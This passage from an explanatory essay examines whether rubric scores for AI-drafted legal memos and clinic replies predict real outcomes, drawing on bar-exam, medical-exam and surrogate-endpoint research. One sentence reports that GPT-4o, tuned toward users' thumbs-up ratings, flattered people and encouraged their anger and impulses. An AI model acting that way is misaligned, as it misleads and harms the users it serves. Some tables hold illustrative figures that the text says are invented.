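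For this reason, Yang and colleagues rejected case results as a standard of quality for JudgmentBench. They discuss a test in which lawyers see two opposing briefs (written arguments to a court) and say which one the winning side filed. A method of judging might do well on this test only by detecting the stronger case, or do badly even though it judged the briefs correctly.

*Does Lawyering Matter?* (Tippett, Alexander and colleagues, 2022) tried to predict judges' rulings from the briefs in 444 US employment cases. In each case, one side had asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial. Employers made 98% of these requests, and judges granted 76%. The table shows how well different kinds of information predicted whether a brief won, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

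| Information used | Predictive success |
|---|---|
| Which side filed the brief | 0.481 |
| How often the brief cited each court decision | 0.152 |
| The 100 most informative citations | 0.401 |
| Results of other briefs with shared citations, all briefs | 0.477 |
| The same method, only briefs opposing the request | 0.189 |
| The same method, only briefs making the request | 0.177 |
| Hedging words such as "however" | 0.061 |
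| Average sentence length | 0 |

Shared citations predicted rulings about as well as knowing which side had filed the brief, and Tippett and colleagues conclude from this that legal research matters a great deal. But employers and employees tend to cite different decisions, and citations alone predicted fairly well which side had written a brief (0.420). Citations may therefore have predicted rulings largely because they indicated which side had filed the brief. Analyzing each side's briefs separately avoids this problem, and those results are much weaker.

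Even those results don't isolate a lawyer's skill. One of the most informative citations was to *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, which held that a personality conflict can be a legitimate reason for firing someone. A lawyer might cite it because they researched thoroughly or because the client's facts happen to match. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which from the text of a brief. They also had no measure of each judge's approach.

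LLRX's *From Judging Lawyers to Predicting Outcomes* (2018) describes a more direct test of a score, reported by the makers of the scoring software, Clerk. The program graded opposing briefs in California appeals and then predicted the winner. It was right 72% of the time overall, 79% when the court upheld the earlier decision and 56% when the court reversed it. Those figures imply that the court upheld about 70% of the decisions, so always predicting that result would have been right almost as often.

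Clerk's predictions were still somewhat informative. By the same calculation, about 53% of the appeals it predicted would succeed did, compared with 19% of the others. But a strong appeal can make it easier to write a good brief, so the difference doesn't show that better writing won any of the cases.

In 2006 Timothy Johnson, Paul Wahlbeck and James Spriggs analysed the private grades that Justice Harry Blackmun gave lawyers for their oral arguments at the US Supreme Court, and found that the side with the better grade was more likely to win. However, Blackmun also voted in these cases, and he may have been more impressed by arguments he already agreed with. Feldman and Corley report in *Does Quality Matter?* that better oral argument is still linked to winning after allowing for the quality of the briefs. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the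 Outcome of Supreme Court*, how well briefs are written may matter less than many lawyers think.

### Assigning lawyers at random

Lawyers and clients usually choose each other, so a lawyer with many wins may simply attract strong cases. A Philadelphia court rule allowed a fairer comparison. From April 1993, the court assigned every fifth murder defendant who couldn't afford a lawyer to the public defenders, a team of salaried defence lawyers. Judges appointed private lawyers for the rest. In *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, Anderson and Heaton (2012) followed 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

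Some defendants did not keep the type of lawyer the court first assigned. Some hired their own, and public defenders had to give up cases that created conflicts of interest. At the formal arraignment, an early court hearing, only 59.2% of defendants assigned to a public defender still had one, while 15.5% of those assigned to a private lawyer had a public defender.

Comparing defendants by the lawyer they ended up with would therefore bring back the original problem, since those who switched may have had unusual cases. Anderson and Heaton instead compared the groups as the court first assigned them, then scaled up the difference to allow for switching. For life sentences, the basic calculation is:

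effect of a public defender = (19.5% − 26.2%) / (59.2% − 15.5%) ≈ −15 percentage points

The fraction is the difference in life sentences between the two assigned groups, divided by the difference in how many had a public defender. The method assumes that the first assignment affected the result only by changing who represented the defendant at arraignment.

The table gives Anderson and Heaton's estimates after they also adjusted for the charges and for defendants' characteristics and criminal records. The last column gives the estimates from an ordinary analysis, which compares defendants by the lawyer they ended up with.

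| Result | First assigned a private lawyer | First assigned a public defender | Estimated effect of a public defender | Ordinary analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty of any charge | 80.1% | 79.2% | −3.7 points | −3.0 points |
| Guilty of murder | 56.5% | 54.3% | −11.0 points | +1.1 points |
| Life sentence | 26.2% | 19.5% | −16.1 points | −4.6 points |
| Expected time in prison | 11.0 years | 9.8 years | −2.6 years | −0.7 years |
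| Pleaded guilty to at least one charge | 28.1% | 38.4% | +21.3 points | +13.5 points |

The 16.1-point fall in life sentences is a relative reduction of 62%, and an ordinary analysis would have missed most of it. The evidence on murder convictions is weaker. Without the adjustments, the estimated fall in convictions was only 5.1 points and could have been due to chance. The adjusted estimate is statistically significant by itself, but not after correcting for testing many outcomes.

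These results show that lawyers can change the outcome of even very serious cases, but not which parts of their work mattered. The public defenders worked in pairs with investigators, while a private lawyer received a flat fee of $1,333 to prepare a case that ended before trial, or $2,000 for one that went to trial. Anderson and Heaton think part of the benefit came from persuading clients to plead guilty to lesser charges, which a rubric for written arguments wouldn't credit.

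Good legal work can also fail to change results. Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, studied people in Massachusetts appealing decisions about unemployment benefits. The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run law office with a good reputation, offered to represent a randomly chosen group of them. The offer had no statistically significant effect on whether they won, but it delayed their cases by about two weeks. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients had wrongly been refused benefits and would eventually win, so the delay probably made them wait longer for their money.

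The study covered 207 people, enough to reliably detect only a difference of at least roughly 20 percentage points in the rate of winning, so a smaller benefit is possible. Greiner and Pattanayak also warn that the effect of representation does not measure how good the lawyers were. The people who sought help may have been unusually capable, the hearings may have been easy to manage alone, or the issues may have been simple.

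A client's result can depend as much on the court as on the legal help. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2013), in *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance*, randomly offered people facing eviction either full representation or more limited assistance. In a Massachusetts district court, about two thirds of those offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one third of those offered limited assistance. A companion trial in a Massachusetts housing court found no clear difference. If a firm had scored the lawyers' work in both courts, equally good scores could have gone with a large benefit in one court and no clear benefit in the other.

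A legal aid office could test AI in the same way, by giving a tool to randomly chosen clients or lawyers and following their cases. In 2025 Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues ran a randomised trial of AI tools with law students working on hypothetical assignments. The trial could measure the speed and quality of the students' work, but not outcomes for clients.

Even a trial with real cases wouldn't automatically validate a rubric. If clients won more often when their lawyers had the tool, that would show the tool helped. But comparing those clients' high-scoring and low-scoring memos would bring back the problem of the two leases, because nobody assigned the scores at random.

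### Results that arrive before the verdict

A law firm can also track smaller results that depend more directly on the document. Most arrive sooner than a verdict, but each leaves much of the document's quality unmeasured.

| Result | Typical wait | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections by a supervising lawyer | Hours to days | Errors the supervisor overlooks |
| Filings that a court rejects | Days to weeks | Bad arguments in the correct form |
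| Court sanctions | Weeks to years | Faults that nobody notices or reports |
| Later amendments to a contract | Months to years | Flaws that no dispute or deal exposes |
| Negligence claims | Years | Small losses and errors the client never discovers |

Supervisors' corrections are the easiest data to collect, since the firm needs only the AI system's draft and the version that went to the client. The firm should hide the rubric score from the supervisor and count changes to dates, rules and advice separately from changes to style, because some supervisors rewrite everything. Even then, corrections measure an expert's opinion of the document rather than the client's outcome.

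A rejected filing is a more definite event, but court staff mostly check formal matters such as signatures, fees and deadlines. A rubric that predicted rejections well might be measuring only whether the AI system can follow filing instructions. Contract amendments can concern substance, but they often have nothing to do with the quality of the contract. For example, a landlord and tenant may change a well-written lease because the tenant wants more space.

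Sanctions, the penalties a court imposes for misconduct, depend partly on how strict the judge is. Professional discipline, which can end a lawyer's career, varies similarly. In 2019 the authorities publicly disciplined about 1 in 100 lawyers in Alabama and Iowa, but only about 1 in 1,000 in Alaska and Rhode Island. Differences in enforcement are a more likely explanation than a tenfold difference in competence.

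Negligence claims are closest to the harm a client suffers, but they are slow and rare. In England and Wales, a client usually has six years to sue and sometimes longer. Suppose the café owner's firm waits six years and then counts the claims over its 10,000 memos. Clients have brought 8 claims over the 8,000 memos that scored at least 90%, and 4 over the other 2,000. The rate is twice as high for the lower-scoring memos. But if scores had no connection with claims, the lower-scoring group would still receive at least 4 of the 12 about one time in five, so chance could easily explain the difference.

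### Bar examinations and later legal work

Licensing examinations avoid some of these problems because researchers can compare one score with years of a person's work. In most of the United States, law graduates must pass a bar examination before they can practise, but researchers had rarely tested whether higher scorers became better lawyers.

According to UC Law SF (2025), a Nevada study began after the law school's dean, David Faigman, criticised California's high pass mark and Rick Trachok, who chaired Nevada's board of bar examiners, defended the bar examination. The two decided to collect evidence together. With Jenny Kwon and other colleagues, they invited 1,414 lawyers who had taken the Nevada examination between 2014 and early 2020, and 524 took part.

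Nevada Lawyer (2023) describes the participants as lawyers with one to five years' experience. Each participant named two supervisors, two peers and a judge who could assess their work. These assessors rated them on 26 skills, using a scale from 1 to 5 with examples of behaviour at each level. Most participants also rated themselves.

| Who rated the lawyer | Passed at the first attempt | Score one standard deviation higher |
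|---|---|---|
| The lawyer | +1% | +1% |
| Peers | +1% | 0% |
| Supervisors | +5% | +2% |
| Judges | +6% | +4% |

Each percentage is a share of five points, so 4% means 0.2 points. Of the differences associated with passing on the first attempt, only the one in supervisors' ratings was statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the examination doesn't meaningfully predict how effective a lawyer will be.

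The percentages may understate the relationship. Raters seldom used the bottom of the scale, and no peer gave an average rating below 2.5, so 0.2 points could separate quite different lawyers. Before any adjustment, a first-time score or pass explained up to 12% of the variation in one group's ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. That correlation is too weak to judge an individual lawyer by.

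UC Law SF also reports that nearly half of those who failed the examination on their first attempt later performed as well as, or better than, those who passed. If examination results were unrelated to performance, we would expect about half to match or beat the typical lawyer who passed, so this finding is consistent with a weak relationship.

The performance test is the part of the examination most relevant to AI rubrics, because candidates receive a file of documents and complete a lawyer's task, much as an AI system does when it drafts a memo. Performance test scores explained no more than 3% of the variation in any group's ratings, compared with up to 10% for the multiple-choice part. A realistic task therefore does not guarantee that a score will predict later work. The national version has only two 90-minute tasks, so one unfamiliar topic or one bad hour can change a candidate's score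 considerably.

Nevada's Supreme Court has since approved a new licensing system, which takes effect in February 2027. It replaces the national multiple-choice exam with a shorter test of basic law that students can take earlier, and adds supervised practice and a Nevada performance test. Trachok said he would not have been willing to drop the national exam without the study. The new performance test will need its own evidence, because scores on the old one poorly predicted lawyers' ratings.

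Studies that use discipline instead of ratings have found a clearer link. In 2017 Jeffrey Kinsler examined the records of 7,256 Tennessee lawyers and found that those who passed the bar exam on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. But discipline is rare, and it often concerns matters the exam doesn't test, such as failing to keep clients informed. Lawyers who work alone or in small firms are also more likely to be disciplined. If people who fail the first time are more likely to end up in such jobs, the type of job could explain part of the difference.

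### Medical examinations, complaints and deaths

Medical researchers have followed more people for longer. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) included all 3,424 doctors who took Canada's clinical skills examination between 1993 and 1996 and went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec. The researchers tracked complaints to the medical authorities until 2005, covering 2 to 12 years of practice for each doctor.

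The examination used actors trained to play patients. According to NEJM Clinician, candidates had to handle situations such as a terminally ill patient refusing treatment and an adolescent needing advice about birth control. Patients later filed 1,116 complaints against the doctors, and after an investigation the authorities upheld 696 for further action.

Patient Care Online's *MDs with Poor Communication Skills Prime Targets for Patient Complaints* reports that doctors whose communication scores were two standard deviations lower had 38% more of these retained complaints (95% interval 18% to 61%). That is an additional 1.17 complaints per 100 doctors per year, on top of an average of about 3.1. Low scores therefore identified doctors at higher risk, but in any one year most of them had no retained complaint.

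Different parts of the examinations predicted different complaints. Wellbery reports in *Tips from Other Journals* that multiple-choice scores were related to complaints overall but not to those about communication or quality of care. Communication scores were most strongly linked to complaints among the lowest-scoring doctors. Complaints are also a biased measure, because patients may complain about rudeness even when the treatment was right and overlook a mistake by a charming doctor.

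In 2024 Bradley Gray and colleagues compared exam scores with patient deaths, which don't depend on a patient's willingness to complain. They studied 6,898 newly trained US hospital doctors and about 455,000 hospital stays by older patients, comparing doctors in the top and bottom quarters on the internal medicine certification exam, which mainly tests knowledge. Patients of doctors in the top quarter were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days (95% interval 3.1% to 13.0%). About 3.5% of all patients died within that time, so the difference was roughly 3 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays.

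Gray and colleagues also examined the ratings that supervisors gave these doctors at the end of their training. Doctors with high overall ratings had no better patient outcomes than those with low ratings. Although the supervisors had watched the doctors work for years, their ratings predicted patients' survival less well than a written test did.

The study didn't assign patients to doctors at random, but hospital patients seldom choose which of these doctors will treat them. That makes the comparison fairer than one between doctors with their own regular patients. Several of the researchers worked for the board that runs the examination.

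### Why the examination studies disagree

The studies measured different abilities and compared them with different results.

| Study | Score | People followed | Later result | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Bar examination | 524 lawyers | Ratings by judges, supervisors and peers | Weak |
| Kinsler | Passing at the first or second attempt | 7,256 lawyers | Professional discipline | Twice the risk after a second attempt |
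| Tamblyn and colleagues | Communication with actors playing patients | 3,424 doctors | Retained complaints | 38% more for scores two standard deviations lower |
| Gray and colleagues | Medical knowledge | 6,898 doctors | Deaths within seven days | 8% lower risk for the top quarter than the bottom |

The communication test and the complaints both depended on how a doctor treats people. The Nevada examination mostly tested legal knowledge and writing under time pressure, while the ratings also covered skills such as working with others. A rubric for legal memos may likewise predict corrections to citations but not whether clients understand the advice they receive.

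The Nevada result also depends on how well the ratings measured the quality of legal work. Different groups of raters agreed only modestly about the same lawyer. Raters who gave a lawyer high marks for one skill tended to do so for the others, which may partly reflect a general impression of the person. Participants also chose who would rate them. These limits matter because of Gray's finding about supervisors. If ratings are a poor guide to clients' results, an examination could predict those results well and still have little relationship with the ratings.

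None of these studies can show how people who never passed would have practised, because without a licence they had no clients or patients. If the examination mainly keeps out people who would have done serious harm, a study of those who passed will miss its greatest benefit. The Nevada study included lawyers who failed once and passed later, but they provide only partial evidence about people who never passed.

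Researchers could study more low scorers on Canada's clinical skills examination than on the earlier knowledge examination. Among doctors who entered practice, clinical skills scores ranged over about seven standard deviations, compared with about four for the knowledge examination (Medical Council of Canada, 2009). Statisticians can partly correct for a narrow range of scores, but they have to make assumptions about the people missing from the data.

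### From a person to one AI memo

An examination score describes a person, so researchers can compare it with years of that person's work, whereas a rubric score usually describes one document. At the Canadian rate of about 3 retained complaints per 100 doctors per year, a doctor who has 3,000 patient visits a year would receive one roughly every 100,000 visits. Researchers could detect a pattern across thousands of doctors, but they couldn't use complaints to check the score for a single visit.

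The closest AI equivalent of an examination score is the average score of one version of a system across many tasks. A law firm could compare several systems' averages with how often each system's work was followed by problems for clients. This might show which system to buy, but not whether a memo scoring 95% is safer than one from the same system scoring 85%. With only five or six systems, the firm would also have far less evidence than a study of thousands of doctors, however many memos each system had written.

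An examination also relies on candidates having abilities it doesn't test. A graduate who can explain the law on ending a lease can probably also notice that two dates in a file conflict, because people tend to learn these skills together. An AI system may explain the law very well but miss the conflicting dates. A high benchmark score is therefore weaker evidence of how well an AI system will do other tasks than the same score would be for a person.

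Copies of an AI system also share the same mistakes. If a newly licensed lawyer misunderstands how to count a notice period, that lawyer's clients are at risk, but an AI system with the same misunderstanding can repeat the error in every lease memo at every firm that uses it. A lawyer's examination score also stays with the same person for a whole career, whereas a developer can replace the system behind a product overnight, so a result that took six years to collect may describe a version that no one uses any more.

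## How should a study that tests a rubric against outcomes be designed?

A good study scores the work before anyone knows the outcomes, follows up high-scoring and low-scoring work in the same way, and hides the scores from the people who judge the outcomes. It also has to be large, because serious harm is rare. It can show whether scores predict outcomes, but only a trial can show whether raising scores improves outcomes.

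### A protocol for a group of clinics

Suppose a group of clinics uses an AI system to draft replies to patients' messages about new symptoms. A doctor checks each draft, changes it if necessary and sends it. A model grader scores the drafts with a rubric. The clinics expect 12,000 messages over six months, each from a different patient, and want to know whether the scores help predict how patients fare.

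Researchers first write down the claim that the score has to support, which must be more specific than "higher scores mean better care" to be testable. In a study of clinics' draft replies to patients, the claim could be that patients whose drafts score below 60% are at least 1.5 times as likely as other patients with similar problems to need unplanned hospital care within 14 days. If the claim holds, the clinics could use the score to decide which drafts need a second doctor. They still couldn't send high-scoring drafts unchecked, because a doctor checks every reply in the study.

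The clinics then freeze the criteria, the weights, the score bands and the version of the grader. If staff rewrite a criterion after seeing which patients went to hospital, they need new patients to test the new rubric. Before the follow-up begins, they can also run a quick check that Thomas and colleagues call a controlled degradation. Staff take good replies, delete the advice to seek urgent care or insert a wrong dose, and see how far the score falls. If it barely falls, the rubric isn't ready to be tested in a six-month follow-up.

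The main outcome should matter to patients and be possible to establish without reading the reply. Unplanned hospital care meets both conditions. The clinics also ask patients to rate their symptoms from 0 to 100 on day 14. Satisfaction would be a poor main outcome, because approval can be the wrong thing to measure even when it comes from real users. Thomas and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o and ended up with a model that flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulses.

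The clinics should publish in advance which outcomes they will test and how they will analyze them. If they tested ten independent outcomes and the score predicted none of them, they would still have a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" link (1 − 0.95^10). Abaluck (2025) registered the main outcomes of the Nigerian study, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, a week before it began. The plan should also state whether the analysis counts messages or patients. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, Thomas and colleagues found that experiment results differed by 20% depending on whether analysts grouped the data by interaction, session or person.

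During the study, the grader scores every draft as soon as the system writes it, and the clinics hide the scores from the doctors. A doctor who saw a score of 45% would probably check that draft more carefully, which could change the outcome the score is supposed to predict. The grader also scores the version the doctor sends.

Hospital records can cover all 12,000 patients. Expert review costs more, so the clinics choose 300 drafts at random from each score band and have doctors audit them for serious errors. Two other doctors decide whether each hospital visit was unplanned and related to the message. They work from a summary that leaves out the reply, the score and the version of the AI system.

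The clinics should test these arrangements before relying on them. In the Nigerian study, the order in which physicians saw the two care plans was not properly random for nearly four weeks. Abaluck and colleagues discarded the physicians' judgments from that period, which covered 169 of 660 visits, but could keep the laboratory results.

### Reporting the results

The clinics should report outcomes for every score band. The results might look like this:

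| Rubric score | Patients | Unplanned hospital care | Rate (95% interval) | Serious errors in 300 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 1,500 | 60 | 4.0% (3.1% to 5.1%) | 36 |
| 60% to 74% | 3,000 | 75 | 2.5% (2.0% to 3.1%) | 18 |
| 75% to 89% | 4,500 | 81 | 1.8% (1.5% to 2.2%) | 9 |
| 90% or more | 3,000 | 48 | 1.6% (1.2% to 2.1%) | 6 |

Patients in the lowest band needed hospital care about 2.1 times as often as the rest (95% interval 1.6 to 2.7). This only just supports the claim, and the clinics haven't yet adjusted for how ill the patients were. The difference between the top two bands could easily be due to chance, so the table gives no good reason to think that a draft scoring 95% is safer than one scoring 80%.

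As in the law firm's audit, the clinics should also find out why the scoring missed the six serious errors in the top band.

A single correlation would hide much of this. If 1% of patients in one half of the sample and 3% in the other needed hospital care, the correlation between which half a patient was in and whether they needed that care would be only 0.07, even though the second rate is three times the first.

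The clinics should also compare the rubric with simpler ways of predicting the outcome. They could take pairs of patients, one who needed hospital care and one who didn't, and count how often each measure ranks the patient who needed care as higher risk. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Length of the draft | 55% |
| One overall mark from the same grader, without the rubric | 58% |
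| Rubric score | 59% |
| Patient's age, illnesses and symptoms | 74% |
| Patient's details and rubric score | 75% |

With these invented results, the rubric would predict hospital care slightly better than length would, but hardly better than a single overall mark. It would also add little to what the clinics already know about the patient. Much of the difference between the score bands might then arise because sicker patients send messages that are harder to answer.

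A law firm could follow the same protocol, with missed deadlines or lost legal rights as the main outcome.

### When only high-scoring work is released

Suppose the AI system discards low-scoring drafts and tries again until a draft scores well. Patients then receive replies with a narrow range of scores, which weakens the correlation between score and outcome even if the rubric is as good as before:

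r = kR / √(1 − R² + k²R²)

Here R is the correlation across all drafts, r is the correlation among released drafts, and k is the standard deviation of the released scores divided by the standard deviation of all scores. If R is 0.50 and k is 0.50, r is 0.25 / √0.8125, or about 0.28. The score would appear to explain 8% of the variation in patients' symptoms instead of 25%.

In *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017) simulated 1,000 applicants to a medical school that admitted the best 20% on a test and school grades combined. The test's correlation with later success was 0.57 among all applicants but 0.37 among those admitted. They cite the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance exam by how well it ranks those admitted.

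Researchers can estimate the full correlation by running the formula in reverse, as RDocumentation's *rangeCorrection* sets out:

R = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

Here u is the full spread divided by the restricted spread, or 2 in this example. The correction assumes that the relationship follows a straight line, that outcomes vary equally at every score, and that the score alone determined what was released. These assumptions can easily fail, for example if drafts scoring below 40% are much more dangerous than the trend among higher-scoring drafts would suggest. Researchers can also correct too much. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that they had done so systematically, and that hiring methods predict job performance considerably less well than people had thought.

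Collecting the missing data is better. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers in which people who failed the theory test could still take the practical test, so the researchers could see how low scorers drove. The clinics can't send patients dangerous advice to see what happens, but instead of discarding all the low-scoring drafts, they can pass a random share to the doctors to correct as usual.

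### When staff check only the low scores

Checking low-scoring drafts first is a sensible way to find errors, but it gives misleading evidence of how well the score predicts them. If the error rates in the 300-draft samples hold for each whole band, the 12,000 drafts contain about 555 serious errors, 180 of them in the lowest band. Staff who checked only that band would miss the other 375. Every error they recorded would be in a low-scoring draft, so the rubric would seem to identify every draft with a serious error.

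Adding a few high-scoring drafts solves the problem only if the analysis accounts for the small fraction of them that staff checked. Suppose staff check every draft below 60% and a random 5% of the rest. They would find the 180 errors in the lowest band and about 19 others, so 90% of recorded errors would be in low-scoring drafts. But because staff checked only one in 20 of the other drafts, each of those 19 errors should count as 20. With that weighting, the lowest band's share of errors falls to about a third.

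Uneven follow-up can also change the outcome. If nurses call only the patients with low-scoring replies, they will send some of those patients to hospital, and the low scores will appear to have predicted the visits.

### How many patients does a study need?

Suppose the clinics want to compare two versions of the AI system in a randomised trial, and hope that the new version will reduce unplanned hospital care from 2.0% to 1.6%. The usual formula for the number of patients in each arm is:

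n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The figure 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists:

n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0157) / 0.004² ≈ 17,300

The trial therefore needs about 34,600 patients in all, before allowing for clustering. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so 100 patients of one doctor provide less information than 100 patients of different doctors. If the clinics randomise doctors, they have to multiply the number of patients by:

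1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per doctor and ρ is the correlation between outcomes for patients of the same doctor. Even a ρ of 0.01 makes a large difference:

| Patients per doctor | Multiplier | Patients per arm | Doctors per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.19 | 20,600 | 1,030 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 34,500 | 345 |
| 1,000 | 10.99 | 190,000 | 190 |

With this ρ, each arm needs at least 173 doctors, however many patients each one sees. The whole Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians. The clinics could avoid most of the increase in sample size by randomising messages instead of doctors, so that every doctor receives drafts from both versions. But doctors might then learn something from one version's drafts and use it to improve the other's.

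A study needs far fewer patients if the outcome is more common. For example, if 20% of patients write again because the reply didn't help, detecting the same one-fifth reduction, to 16%, takes about 1,440 patients per arm before adjusting for clustering. Comparing score bands can also take fewer patients than comparing systems, because the differences may be larger. If 3.0% of patients in one band and 1.5% in another need hospital care, about 1,530 patients per band are enough.

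### When doctors correct the drafts

A doctor who fixes a bad draft protects the patient but weakens the link between the draft's score and the outcome. Suppose 1,000 low-scoring drafts contain 100 serious errors and 1,000 high-scoring drafts contain 20. Doctors catch 90% of the errors in the low-scoring drafts, which look careless, but only half of those in the high-scoring drafts, which read well. Ten errors from each group then reach patients. Outcomes would show no link with the score, even though the low-scoring drafts contained five times as many errors.

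The clinics therefore need to keep each draft, the version sent and a record of the changes. They can compare the sent version's score with patients' outcomes to test whether the score predicts how the whole service performs. Good results while doctors check every reply are weak evidence that the clinics could stop checking. To find out what would happen without the doctors, the clinics need blinded experts to judge the uncorrected drafts.

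### Would raising the score improve the outcome?

Medical researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, an early or inexpensive measurement that replaces the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure instead of strokes. According to Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, 17% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main endpoint, depending on the field and the definition. If the clinics adopt a new AI system because it earns higher rubric scores, they are using the score as a surrogate for patients' health.

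A score can predict outcomes well and still fail in this role. Suppose the old system answers 5,000 messages about minor complaints and 5,000 about complicated ones. Its replies to the minor complaints score high and 1% of those patients need hospital care, while its replies to the complicated ones score low and 3% of those patients need it. The new system also scores high on 4,000 of the complicated messages, but its advice helps those patients no more than the old system's did.

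| | Old system | New system: forecast from scores | New system: actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring replies | 1.0% of 5,000 | 1.0% of 9,000 | 1.9% of 9,000 |
| Low-scoring replies | 3.0% of 5,000 | 3.0% of 1,000 | 3.0% of 1,000 |
| All patients | 2.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

Higher scores go with better outcomes under both systems, but raising the scores did not improve anyone's outcome. Scores and outcomes were related only because minor complaints are easier both to answer and to recover from.

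Improving a surrogate can even do harm. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. It enrolled patients only if a drug had already suppressed their extra beats, so the surrogate had improved before the comparison began. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) reports that earlier drug-company data on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of this danger.

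In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal test for surrogates. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain his central requirement, which is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, a study of multiple sclerosis, gives the test as four conditions:

| Prentice's condition | What it would mean for the clinics |
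|---|---|
| The treatment improves the outcome | Fewer patients need hospital care with the new system |
| The treatment improves the surrogate | The new system's replies score higher |
| The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | Patients with higher-scoring replies fare better |
| The treatment has no further effect on the outcome after adjusting for the surrogate | For replies with the same score, it makes no difference which system wrote them |

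The new system in the example fails the last condition, because 1.9% of patients who received its high-scoring replies needed hospital care, compared with 1.0% under the old system. It also fails the condition that the treatment improves the outcome.

Passing would not prove the rubric valid either. A small trial may find no further effect because it lacks the power to detect one, as *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* describes. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, a surrogate can also meet the conditions without any causal link to the outcome, because the conditions don't account for causes that the two share.

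Researchers now prefer to pool many trials and check whether treatments that changed the surrogate more also changed the outcome more. Weir and Taylor distinguish this from a link between surrogate and outcome among individual patients. In 123 drug trials with 613,815 participants, larger reductions in blood pressure went with larger reductions in strokes and deaths. But the benefits differed between classes of drug, and Manyara and colleagues want more evidence before anyone assumes that the relationship holds for a surgical treatment.

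The equivalent for a rubric would be a series of randomised trials, each comparing two versions of an AI system on both scores and outcomes. At 34,600 patients per trial, ten trials would need 346,000. Pooling the results can allow for smaller trials, but the total would still be far more patients than one group of clinics could provide.

### Calibrating scores to a few known outcomes

Several recent methods combine scores for all the work with outcomes for a small part of it. The best known is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for using machine-learning predictions in science. To estimate an average, the researcher calculates:

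estimate = average prediction for all cases + average of (actual − predicted) for the followed-up cases

Suppose the clinics use rubric scores to predict patients' symptoms on day 14, and the average prediction is 30 out of 100. They then interview 400 patients chosen at random and find that symptoms are on average 4 points worse than predicted. The corrected estimate of the average for all patients is 34.

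This works even if the predictions are inaccurate. But *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) notes that the researcher can't have used the followed-up cases to build the predictions, and that those cases must come from the same population as the rest. Patients who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse, so 400 volunteers can't be assumed to represent the rest. *PPI++* (2023) warns that with poor predictions, the original method can give a less precise answer than the followed-up cases alone. Its improved version gives predictions less weight when they are less useful.

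How much follow-up this saves depends on the correlation, r, between prediction and outcome. With the best weighting and many more scored cases than followed-up ones, n interviews are worth about n / (1 − r²):

| Correlation between prediction and outcome | What 400 follow-ups are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2,100 |
| 0.50 | 530 |
| 0.07 | 402 |

The last row uses the correlation from the earlier example, in which one group needed hospital care three times as often as the other. Calibration can therefore save a lot when the expensive label is an expert's rating that closely follows the score, but it saves almost nothing when the label is a rare outcome.

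Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, adapted the idea to comparing AI systems. Their method uses one system's work to learn how to convert a cheap score into a trusted label, optionally adjusting for length, and then applies the conversion to other systems. The resulting averages are correct only if the conversion's errors average out to zero for each new system. Landesberg and Narayan call this condition transport and recommend testing it with 50 to 200 trusted labels per system.

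The researchers tested the method on 4,961 chat prompts and five systems. Calibration raised the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value from 0% to about 95%. It improved ranking less, raising the share of pairs in the right order from 91% to 94%. The conversion worked for three of the four new systems but overrated the fourth by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had told that system to be unhelpful, and the transport test detected the error.

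The trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that a cheap grader can stand in for an expensive one, but not that either predicts what happens to people. The recommended tests would also be too small for the clinics' main outcome. Among 200 patients, doubling a 2% rate of hospital visits would mean eight visits instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. The average error can also be zero even when advice is worse than predicted for older patients and better for younger ones.

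The calibration sample also has to resemble the work being judged. In another test, about 51% of the cases were positive, but Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the scores on a set where 30% were positive, and the estimates came out 0.14 too low. If the clinics deliberately follow up more of the patients who went to hospital, they have to correct for that before calibrating.

### Cost, privacy and changing models

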